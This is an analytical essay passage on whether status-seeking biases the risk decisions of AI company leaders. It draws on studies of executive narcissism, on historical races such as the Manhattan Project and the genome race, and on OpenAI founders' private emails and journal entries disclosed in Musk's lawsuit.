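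In *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011), Chatterjee and Hambrick give two reasons to trust the narcissism index, even though it draws on annual report photographs that a designer might have chosen. First, executives who moved between companies kept similar scores, while successive executives at the same company often had quite different ones. Second, when securities analysts who specialised in technology rated 40 of the executives for narcissism, their ratings agreed closely with the index, with a correlation of 0.82 (a perfect match would be 1). However, the analysts knew the executives partly through their publicity, so both measures may reflect the executives' public image.

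Chatterjee and Hambrick dropped the measure of speech from the index in their 2011 study because it no longer agreed with the other measures. American companies' interviews had become more scripted after a 2002 law tightened the rules on corporate reporting, and executives talked about themselves less. The remaining measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.29 to 0.48. A large pay gap may also show that an executive is powerful, or that his board thinks he is worth the money.

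*Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the index has nonetheless become the most common measure of narcissism in chief executives. Other researchers have used videos or the size of an executive's signature, and Junge and colleagues built a new measure from LinkedIn profiles. The findings in this field don't all agree. One study in their survey linked narcissism to fraud by managers, while another linked it to less corporate misconduct. The index seems good enough to show a tendency across a hundred executives, but it would be a poor way to diagnose any one executive, including the head of an AI company.

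### Applause and results

In their 2011 study, Chatterjee and Hambrick compared two things that might make chief executives bolder, their company's actual performance and praise for them in the press. In the first sample, of 152 chief executives in computer hardware and software, the measure of risk-taking was their companies' total spending on research, new equipment and acquisitions, all of which have uncertain returns. In the second, of 131 executives who had made major acquisitions, it was how far above the market price they had paid.

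Good results and praise generally made executives bolder, but highly narcissistic executives responded much less to results and much more to praise than others did. A flattering profile could therefore encourage a highly narcissistic executive to spend more after a bad year, when a less narcissistic one would have become cautious.

An AI leader like this might be influenced much more by an admiring interview than by a worrying safety test. This is a guess, because the results in the study were profits and share prices, which every chief executive sees and which don't measure danger. The praise may also have reflected an executive's real prospects, which the accounts did not yet show. Still, the finding suggests checking a company's records to see whether its leader's plans changed after technical results or after publicity.

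Chatterjee and Hambrick also explain why knowing the average odds may not restrain an executive. Executives interviewed by the researcher Zur Shapira denied that business risks were like gambling. One thought what counted was "my ability to influence whatever goes on after the moment of choice". A leader who thinks this way can accept that most acquisitions fail and still expect his own to succeed. He could likewise accept that advanced AI is dangerous in general and trust himself to handle the danger when it appears.

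A confident executive might be right, so Chatterjee and Hambrick avoid the word "overconfidence". They argue that an observer can call a bet on a coin overconfident because the odds are known, but nobody knows the odds of a particular acquisition, and it is unfair to judge one afterwards by its outcome. Malmendier and Tate could partly meet this objection by averaging the results of many executives' decisions. There are no past results to average for an AI catastrophe, so critics can't yet show that an AI leader is too confident. They can show that he is more confident than other experts, or that his confidence rose for no good reason.

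### Founders and their missions

Most of these executives took over companies that other people had built, whereas many AI leaders founded theirs. In *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) inferred founders' personalities from the language of their Twitter posts, using data on 21,187 start-ups. Successful founders were more adventurous, more energetic and less modest than other people, and they liked being the centre of attention. But they varied, and the researchers identified six types.

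This fits the status explanation but supports it only weakly. Founders use Twitter to promote their companies, so a modest founder may have an immodest account. Even if a founder does love attention, that does not show that it biased their judgement of risk.

Founders' stated missions reveal even less about their motives. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, analysed the tweets and philanthropic websites of the 100 richest people in technology. These people often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other extremely rich people did. So when the head of an AI company says he wants to benefit humanity, his statement does not show that he has an unusual wish to be a hero, or that he is insincere.

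We also cannot tell from a mission statement whether its author only wants a good outcome or also wants to be the one who causes it. Jacinta, who jumped into the pond ahead of a better-placed rescuer, would have said, truthfully, that she wanted the child to live. We would learn more from what she did when somebody else could make the rescue. A mission statement is more informative if it commits its author to something he may later regret, such as giving up control.

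In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed technology entrepreneurs, who tended to support redistribution, which people like them would help pay for, but to oppose government regulation of business. The researchers traced this unusual combination partly to underlying values that the entrepreneurs shared.

An AI leader who fights a safety law may therefore be acting on a dislike of regulation that he had long before he ran an AI company. His opposition counts for little as evidence of greed or vanity unless it goes beyond what other technology entrepreneurs would say about a similar law. Support for such a law is more informative, because it goes against the usual opinion of his peers. (He might still support it to burden smaller competitors.)

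### Scientists who race to be first

Scientists compete for credit more openly than executives do, since the first to publish a discovery gets most of the recognition. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this competition affects research quality in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database that includes objective measures of quality, such as how well the proposed structure fits the experimental data, which lets researchers measure careless work more directly than in most other fields.

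Hill and Stein estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. Projects that looked more important attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster but did poorer work. Each team had to weigh the benefit of more careful work against the risk that another team would publish first.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which would also lower the quality of the work. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among them, the link between a project's promise and poor quality was weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been about equally strong in both groups. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as their methods, but the comparison makes the case for a causal effect of competition considerably stronger.

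A scientist who comes second may lose a job or a grant as well as the glory, so the study cannot separate status from money any better than the studies of executives can. It does show that the way a field gives out credit can affect the quality of the work, even when the people in it are fairly ordinary and not vain. The same pressure could lead AI developers to shorten safety testing most on the systems they consider most important. However, a poor protein structure does limited damage, and another team can improve it later.

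### The failures who are missing

Boldness helps some people get to the top and ruins many others on the way, but all studies of successful leaders leave out the people it ruined. Suppose 1,000 bold founders each have a 10% chance of building a giant company and otherwise go bankrupt, while 1,000 cautious founders each have a 1% chance and otherwise run a small, sound business. On average, 100 bold founders and 10 cautious ones would lead giant companies, and 900 bold founders would be bankrupt.

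A researcher who studies only the largest companies will find that 91% of their leaders are bold. She may conclude that power makes people reckless, although none of these leaders has changed. She may also conclude that boldness makes founders more likely to succeed, because her sample leaves out the 900 who went bankrupt.

Malmendier and Tate included only companies that had appeared at least four times on *Forbes* magazine's lists of the largest American firms between 1984 and 1994. Chatterjee and Hambrick included only executives with at least four years in the job in their study of risky spending. An executive who wrecked his company in two years could easily be absent from both samples, so these studies may underestimate the damage that overconfident or narcissistic leaders do.

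Junge and colleagues cite several studies in which narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders, partly because they want to lead and partly because other people mistake their confidence for ability. A high level of narcissism among AI leaders might therefore reflect only how they got the job, as with overconfident founders who win over investors.

Founders who survive several gambles can also be misled by their success. Suppose 800 founders each take up to three gambles in a row, with an even chance of ruin each time. About 100 will survive all three. Each will remember three brave decisions that worked, and could honestly say that anyone who had warned against them was wrong. If success makes executives bolder, as the 2011 study found, these founders will take a fourth gamble with more confidence than they had at the start, and about half of them will lose it.

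Researchers can reduce the problem by following people from before they succeed, or by tracking changes in the same person. The studies of awards use the second method, which is an important reason to give them more weight than a simple comparison of bold and cautious executives.

### Shareholders and strangers

Nearly all of these studies measure harm to shareholders. When an overconfident executive in the Malmendier and Tate sample announced a takeover bid, a shareholder with $1,000 in the company lost about $9 on average. Shareholders choose to take these risks, can spread their money over many companies, and can sell or vote against the board. People outside an AI company have none of these protections against what it builds.

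It is unclear whether a biased leader is more likely to make mistakes when the risk falls on strangers rather than investors. An executive can see from share prices within days that investors dislike his deal, while a leader may get no warning of a risk to strangers until the harm occurs, which might make mistakes more likely. But many people are more careful with others' lives than with others' money, and in the gambling experiments, the judges' status had no significant effect on medical decisions.

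One finding in the survey by Junge and colleagues does concern outsiders. A 2017 study by Kashmiri, Nicol and Arora found that companies with narcissistic chief executives were more likely to have a product-harm crisis, in which a product turns out to be defective or dangerous. It also found that they launched more new products, and more radical ones. New products probably go wrong more often than old ones even when their makers are careful. Comparing the rate of dangerous faults among similarly novel products would show whether narcissistic leaders are more careless with their customers' safety or only more inventive.

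## Historical cases whose outcomes are known

Studies of executives mostly measure losses to shareholders, but leaders have also made decisions that endangered strangers. In the following four cases, we know what the leaders believed and, for the most part, whether they were right. What they could have found out at the time also matters, because a reasonable belief can turn out to be false.

### The atomic bomb

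The historian Richard Rhodes wrote that the physicist Leo Szilard's deepest ambition was "somehow to save the world". Szilard left Berlin on 30 March 1933, according to The New York Review of Books. That September he conceived the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which he kept secret for six years. After scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn him about atomic weapons.

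Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, quotes that line in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), a warning to people who work on AI. He argues that they may have no rival, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb were racing against nobody. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, assumes that there is a rival.

The historical record supports him about Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had seen no intelligence on their work and assumed that they knew what he knew. The Germans did know it, but they thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They also thought it would use labour and materials that the army needed. The same month, Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale programme.

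The Americans could hardly have discovered in 1942 that the German work was going nowhere, but by the end of 1943 British intelligence had reached that conclusion and told them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while definite doubts remained. (Altman borrowed the project's name when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".) Groves's caution was defensible, given what a Nazi bomb would have meant, but almost no evidence could meet his standard of proof until Allied troops reached the German laboratories. In November 1944 the scientists who travelled with those troops concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

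In the earlier example, Nora's case for building depended on *q*, the chance that her rival would build if she didn't. By late 1944, *q* was close to zero for Germany, but the scientists designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, began to work faster.

One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left. A Polish physicist on the British team, he had joined only to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled a second reason for his unease. Groves had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

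It is tempting to conclude that everybody at Los Alamos had the same facts and only Rotblat acted on them. But in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and that his colleagues did not know this. (The US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* puts the conversation in November.)

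Rotblat's motives may also have been more mixed than the usual story suggests. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Chadwick partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British about French scientists on the project, and it suited Chadwick to remove anyone who was not British. However, Wellerstein dates the quarrel to December, and if Rotblat's own dates are right, he had already asked to leave by then.

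Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945, which the other scientists all knew about, is therefore the fairer test of them. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the brother of the laboratory's director, Robert, says in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity* that "nobody slowed up one little bit". He denies that they kept going because of Japan, and says that "the machinery had caught us in its trap". His colleague Robert Wilson couldn't understand afterwards why he had not walked away, but recalled that the idea "simply was not in the air". Feynman (1981), in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, said "I simply didn't think, okay?" and called it immoral that he had never reconsidered once his reason for joining had gone.

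When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Robert Oppenheimer gave another reason to continue at a meeting that Wilson organised to discuss the question. He said that they should demonstrate the bomb so that the founders of the United Nations would know about it. Everybody agreed and went back to work. The project had begun as a defence against Hitler, and the scientists kept working on it after that reason was gone, which counts against the explanation that they acted from sincere and well-reasoned belief. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the war with Japan gave them a real second reason and most of these accounts date from decades later. But the accounts fit habit and absorption in the work better than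 they fit a wish for glory.

Szilard does not fit the hero explanation well either. By July 1945 he was circulating a petition, which 70 scientists signed, to restrict the use of the bomb. If he wanted to be a hero, that did not stop him from changing his mind when the facts changed. Robert Oppenheimer is harder to classify. In the second part of the film *The Day after Trinity*, his brother says that Oppenheimer wanted to make "a big difference" after the war and found influence hard to give up once he had it. Yet he opposed the immediate development of the hydrogen bomb and lost his influence partly because of it.

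Some of the scientists had also wondered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and concluded that it could not happen. They could settle the question with physics they already understood, but no such calculation exists for advanced AI.

Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. He also thinks they plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, but this is a guess about what would have happened without the project. One of his readers drew what may be the better lesson, that people who have invested heavily in a race find it hard to stop when they learn that their rival is no longer competing. Belfield agreed that stopping is probably harder than not starting.

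### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the economist Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He believed the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The secret estimates he read supported this. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps sooner.

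Ellsberg could do little to check such figures himself. Army and Navy analysts disagreed with them, but the government sidelined those analysts. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, which made a much better count possible.

In the meantime, Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes, he says that he and his colleagues felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect. He told a former teacher that he would gladly do the work unpaid.

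In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four such missiles, against about forty American ones. The declassified intelligence estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but even 25 would have been far too few for the attack he feared. The news also undermined his view of Soviet aims, because leaders planning a surprise attack would surely have built more missiles while they had the chance.

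The self-image of the people at RAND probably did not cause the mistake, because anyone who trusted those estimates would have been alarmed. They certainly felt a sense of mission, and Ellsberg later wrote that access to secrets had helped to mislead him. But the bias seems more likely to have entered earlier. The Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers, gave high figures, while the Army and Navy, its rivals for funding, gave low ones. That pattern fits institutional self-interest at least as well as a wish to be a hero.

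Belfield estimates that fear of the gap brought the development and stockpiling of these missiles forward by about five years. But his own timeline shows that the United States first tested an intercontinental missile, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test and before the report that announced the gap. So the fear cannot have started the American programme, although it may well have enlarged it. As with the bomb, the Americans continued the effort after they learned the truth about the gap.

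### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. He was a prominent effective altruist who funded AI safety research, and in 2022 his companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the prize really was worth twice as much, and he defended playing repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is about 22% higher, but the chance that the world survives is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 840.

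Unlike Ruth and Martin, someone who plays this game may neither want fame nor misjudge the odds. If there is a fault, it is in his moral theory, and neither better information nor less vanity would correct it.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay Alameda's lenders with billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. The customers had not agreed to this. She also said that she prepared seven versions of a balance sheet for a lender, and that he chose one that hid the borrowing. By her account, he already knew about the borrowing. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers asked for their money and it could not pay them.

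A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand. Bankman-Fried denied stealing, described what happened as a failure of risk management, and appealed.

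The administrators of the bankrupt company later arranged to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, with interest. The rise in value of the Anthropic shares helped pay for this. Kaplan did not accept the expected repayment as an excuse. Bankman-Fried had exposed customers to a risk of loss without their consent, regardless of whether his investments succeeded.

People still disagree about whether Bankman-Fried meant what he said about doing good. Shortly after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He said that much of it had, though not all. He later said he had meant the way companies advertise their virtue, not his own giving. Ellison's testimony suggests that he was sincere about at least the theory. She said he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their consequences,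 and thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit that view. She also said he put his chance of becoming US president at 5%, so he may have had large ambitions for himself too.

Both could be true, and the customers' losses would be the same either way. The case shows that a public commitment to altruism does little to protect outsiders. It is weak evidence about status bias because the jury found deliberate deception rather than an honest misjudgement of risk. Many people also gave to the same causes and held similar moral views without defrauding anyone.

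### The race for the human genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish reading human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would do it in three years for a tenth of the cost. He thought the public project was slow and wasteful. Its leaders thought his method, which broke the whole genome into small pieces and used computers to reassemble them, would leave serious gaps. They also feared the company would restrict access to the results.

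Venter's team and academic partners tested the method on the fruit fly and published a largely complete sequence in March 2000. The public project, meanwhile, moved its completion date up to 2003 and hurried to produce a rough draft. On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House, although neither had finished.

Some of the critics' doubts were justified. Three leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that Celera had not really tested its method on the human genome because it had relied so heavily on public data. Celera's scientists disagreed, and the method later became standard for sequencing other species. The public project published its finished sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

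Both sides wanted the credit. Venter said that speed would help patients, and he later disclosed that much of the DNA Celera had sequenced was his own. The rivalry seems to have brought the result forward, though probably not by the full two years, because sequencing machines were also improving. (Celera's parent company sold the new machines to both sides.)

The race did have drawbacks. Like the hurried protein structures that Hill and Stein studied, the first drafts of the genome needed years of correction. The economist Heidi Williams found that Celera's restrictions on its data reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20% to 30%. But rivalry for credit did more good than harm here, largely because nobody's life depended on the drafts being right and other scientists could find and correct the errors.

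### What four cases can prove

The genome race shows that competition for credit does not always end badly, and the atomic bomb project shows that brilliant, well-intentioned people can keep racing after their rival has dropped out. But four cases cannot show how often either happens, or how much ambition adds to the danger.

Some of these cases are famous because something went wrong. When a reader objected that two striking mistakes could not establish a pattern, Belfield conceded that he had not defined the full set of cases or shown that his were typical. He had meant them as a warning to check whether a race is real. He also mentions underestimates of a rival, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. They tested one in 1949, four years after the Americans.

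People who stayed out of the atomic bomb project are even easier to overlook, because their refusals produced no event for historians to explain. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that the physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to work on the bomb.

A fair sample would need a rule that selects cases without regard to how they ended. For example, researchers could list every large technical project that an American, British or Soviet leader proposed between 1930 and 2000 because a rival was said to be ahead, including proposals that governments rejected and projects that ended quietly. One group of historians would rate each leader's appetite for status from letters and diaries written before the outcome, without knowing which project the documents concerned. Another group would record whether the rival was really racing, who bore the risk and what harm followed. If leaders with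 a greater appetite for status caused harm more often than others who faced similar rivals and risks, that would support the status explanation.

Even this sample would have gaps, because ambitious people probably keep more papers and governments still hold many of the records. Counting only the harm that occurred would also miss lucky escapes. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between 1/3 and even", but such a count would show only that no nuclear war happened. The researchers would therefore have to estimate how close each project came to disaster, and AI leaders and their critics already dispute judgements of that kind.

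## Private papers and sworn testimony from OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders left emails, text messages and a private journal written while they were still deciding, whereas most of the Los Alamos scientists explained their choices decades later, when they knew how things had turned out. Many of the OpenAI papers became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused them of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders of other frontier labs have not had their private reasoning exposed in this way, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's are typical.

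Opposing lawyers chose most of the extracts. Musk's lawyers looked for passages that made Altman and Brockman seem greedy or dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers looked for passages in which Musk wanted control. Neither side needed to prove how dangerous the founders thought AI was, because the lawsuit was about a charity and its money. The papers are therefore much better evidence of what the founders wanted than of whether those wishes changed their estimates of risk.

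Most of the emails were also attempts to persuade. In 2015, for example, Altman told Musk, who was very rich and already feared Google, that somebody should get ahead of the company. Admissions that embarrassed the writer deserve more weight, and so does Brockman's journal, which he wrote for himself.

### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, pay its researchers like the staff of a start-up, and support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

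This is the replacement argument, but Altman did not say how much safer his own laboratory would be than Google. He may have thought the answer was obvious to Musk, who distrusted Google's Larry Page on safety. But a founder who wanted a reason to start a laboratory would probably also have left out the comparison.

Altman sent a fuller plan in June. He proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This would have given Altman and the others a heroic role, since they would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that was unclear.

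In the same email, Altman proposed some sensible precautions against bias. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also thought that whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. Musk agreed with all of it. That November, in an email published by OpenAI (2024), Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

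People who only wanted glory would have had little reason to propose these limits in private, so the 2015 emails support sincere belief as an explanation. That explanation fits later events less well, because Altman became chief executive and also sat on the board, contrary to the rule he had written down. However, he had qualified that rule with "probably", and OpenAI had changed a great deal by then.

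Altman also suggested waiting to publish a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Perhaps he thought people would listen more to someone building AI. But if the danger came from a race, the main alternative to joining it was regulation that bound everyone, and he put the laboratory first.

Musk cared about how OpenAI would look. In November 2015, while Brockman was drafting the announcement, Musk told him that a figure of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. A large number would attract researchers, so competitive pressure explains his advice just as well as vanity does.

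OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind was about to make the whole team enormous counteroffers, and he suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. About an hour later he reported that the team felt great and that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new staff that they were badly outgunned, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

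On OpenAI's first day, before it had built anything, its leaders had decided that it was morally better than its rival. Nora's case for building depended on the same belief. The messages fit the hero explanation better than anything else from 2015, but they are weak evidence because Musk was trying to stop his staff from leaving, and any recruiter in his position might have written the same. The experiments with debaters suggest that repeating such a message could make him believe it more firmly, whether or not he believed it at first.

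### A warning about openness

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers congratulated Musk on landing a rocket and then criticised OpenAI. Musk, Altman and others had been telling interviewers that making AI open would help keep it safe. The correspondent said openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

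Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour. He explained the worry that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He thought sharing was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

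A few weeks earlier, Musk had publicly defended openness as a protection against misuse. In private, Sutskever justified it as a way to attract staff. This is the best evidence of competitive pressure in the early emails. Sutskever also understood and accepted the critic's argument, which counts somewhat against motivated reasoning. But accepting it required no sacrifice from OpenAI at the time, since he thought the dangerous stage was still some way off.

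The founders partly disclosed this reservation. In a draft answer to a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman wrote that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft.

### Musk and DeepMind

In February 2016, Musk told his co-founders that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". General Groves had reasoned similarly about the Germans. The rule is prudent for a company that wants to survive, but in a dangerous race it makes rivals look closer than they are, which gives everyone a reason to hurry.

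Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He went on:

> Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress.

If DeepMind won, he wrote, it would be really bad news, because its philosophy was one mind to rule the world.

The fear of being beaten and the fear of what the winner would do appear together in one short email. Both would count as enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. To tell them apart, we could look at how Musk felt about a rival he trusted, or whether he tried to make DeepMind safer before competing with it. The published emails contain little discussion of improving someone else's project. This fits the status explanation, but the lawyers had no reason to look for such discussions, and Musk argued with Page in person.

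### The quarrel over control

By the summer of 2017, the founders had realised they needed far more computing power, and therefore far more money, than they had expected. They discussed a for-profit company. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat top human players in a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

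For the next six weeks they argued about who would be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, their go-between with Musk, that their one firm demand was an unbreakable agreement that nobody could have absolute control of AGI. Musk found their list of questions "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

On 13 September he set out his terms. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his influence would fall to 25%, the least he was comfortable with. If everyone else they had chosen for the board was against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". Under these terms his control would be temporary, but his colleagues had to decide whether he would really give it up.

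On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk claimed not to want control of the final AGI but had shown during the negotiations that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. By their account, he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. They pointed out that Musk feared Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's own terms would allow Musk to do the same.

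If Musk said this about the job, he came close to saying outright that he wanted status. Wanting to be seen as the person in charge goes beyond wanting the project to succeed, or even wanting to direct it. But the account comes from two people who were in the middle of a hard negotiation with him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) attributes other reasons to him: he had been hurt in the past by lacking control, and he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He was also providing most of the money, and most large investors would ask for a large say.

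According to OpenAI, Musk wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If that is right, he wanted the money in order to be a hero rather than to live comfortably. Greed and the wish to be a hero would then lead to the same demands, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart.

The letter's writers also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and noted that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals.

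The status explanation predicts that a person's stated reasons will change while the wish stays the same. Brockman and Sutskever noticed Altman's changing reasons at the time, while they still wanted to work with him, but they did not claim to know the real reason. They also praised him for standing his ground over the control of AGI when they had been ready to let the matter drop. Altman replied to the group that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis then told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to think. She did not report an answer to the question about the title.

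In the most revealing passage, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had hidden their concerns because they were afraid of damaging the relationship, "having you think less of us", or losing Musk and Altman as partners. They said they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pressed the issue of control because their shares seemed good enough. They also said they had not seriously considered what success would mean for the world, because it felt arrogant to imagine succeeding.

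The two founders admitted, against their own interest and within weeks of the events, that money and the wish for esteem had made them pay less attention to a risk that would fall on everyone else. No other document supports the second part of the claim about status so directly. Their example also differs from the usual picture of a vain leader who rushes ahead. Their wish for the approval of two more powerful men kept them quiet, much as people in the studies by Caviola and colleagues kept quiet about unlikely disasters.

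They also corrected the mistake themselves. Within days of nearly accepting Musk's terms, they put their concerns in writing and risked losing him, so the bias was real but not strong enough to determine their decision.

Musk replied nine minutes after the letter arrived. He wrote that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for other people's start-up. This is an ordinary complaint from a donor, but it is harder to reconcile with the belief that OpenAI was needed to protect humanity from Google. If OpenAI was needed for that, its funding mattered whether or not he was in charge.

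### Brockman's journal

Greg Brockman's journal also came out through the lawsuit. In one entry from 2017, he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. Musk's side used the journal to argue that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to get rich, and the entry clearly shows that Brockman had thought about it. It fits the admission in the September letter that financial returns had been driving his decisions. The entry is the best single piece of evidence for money, one of the five explanations.

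The journal line may not show why Brockman acted as he did. People write things in a journal that they then decide against, and he could have wondered how to make a billion dollars without choosing the company's structure for that reason. The line also doesn't mention danger, so it would be relevant to risky decisions only if Brockman had taken a more dangerous course because it paid better.

The longer dispute is about Brockman's notes from November 2017, which Musk's lawyers quoted in a court filing. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting the for-profit. In another passage, he called it wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and added, "that'd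 be pretty morally bankrupt".

In January 2026, OpenAI accused Musk of choosing misleading extracts and published longer ones. It said that Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever at the time to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and agree not to quit for a time. According to OpenAI, Brockman was explaining to himself why they should refuse, and they did not promise to stay a nonprofit because that would have been a lie. OpenAI also quotes a note that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and ought to try to make the nonprofit work.

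In context, the line about a lie shows that Brockman was trying to avoid telling one, while the extract alone suggests he was planning to. Context changes the meaning of the other passages less. In the full sentence about honesty, Brockman writes that they still wanted the for-profit "just without him", and elsewhere in the notes he writes that "the true answer is that we want him out". Brockman had also condemned converting the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, a year after Musk left. It says that on his way out he encouraged them to find their own way to raise billions, and that he later turned down offers of shares. The lawsuit was more or less about whether that makes the conversion different from the one Brockman had condemned.

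A passage that OpenAI published in its own defence is better evidence for the status explanation than anything Musk's lawyers quoted. Musk had told Brockman that nobody would give the nonprofit the money it wanted, and that Musk could raise a billion dollars for Tesla in a week. Brockman wrote that the meeting had gone as well as it could have, because they now had a goal, and achieving it would show Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

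In this private journal entry, a founder writes of wanting to beat a particular man at that man's own game, which is a very clear example of status-seeking. But the contest was to raise donations for a nonprofit, the more cautious of the structures under discussion, so the rivalry did no known harm on this occasion. The journal alone is enough to prove the founder's motive, but not to show that it led to harm.

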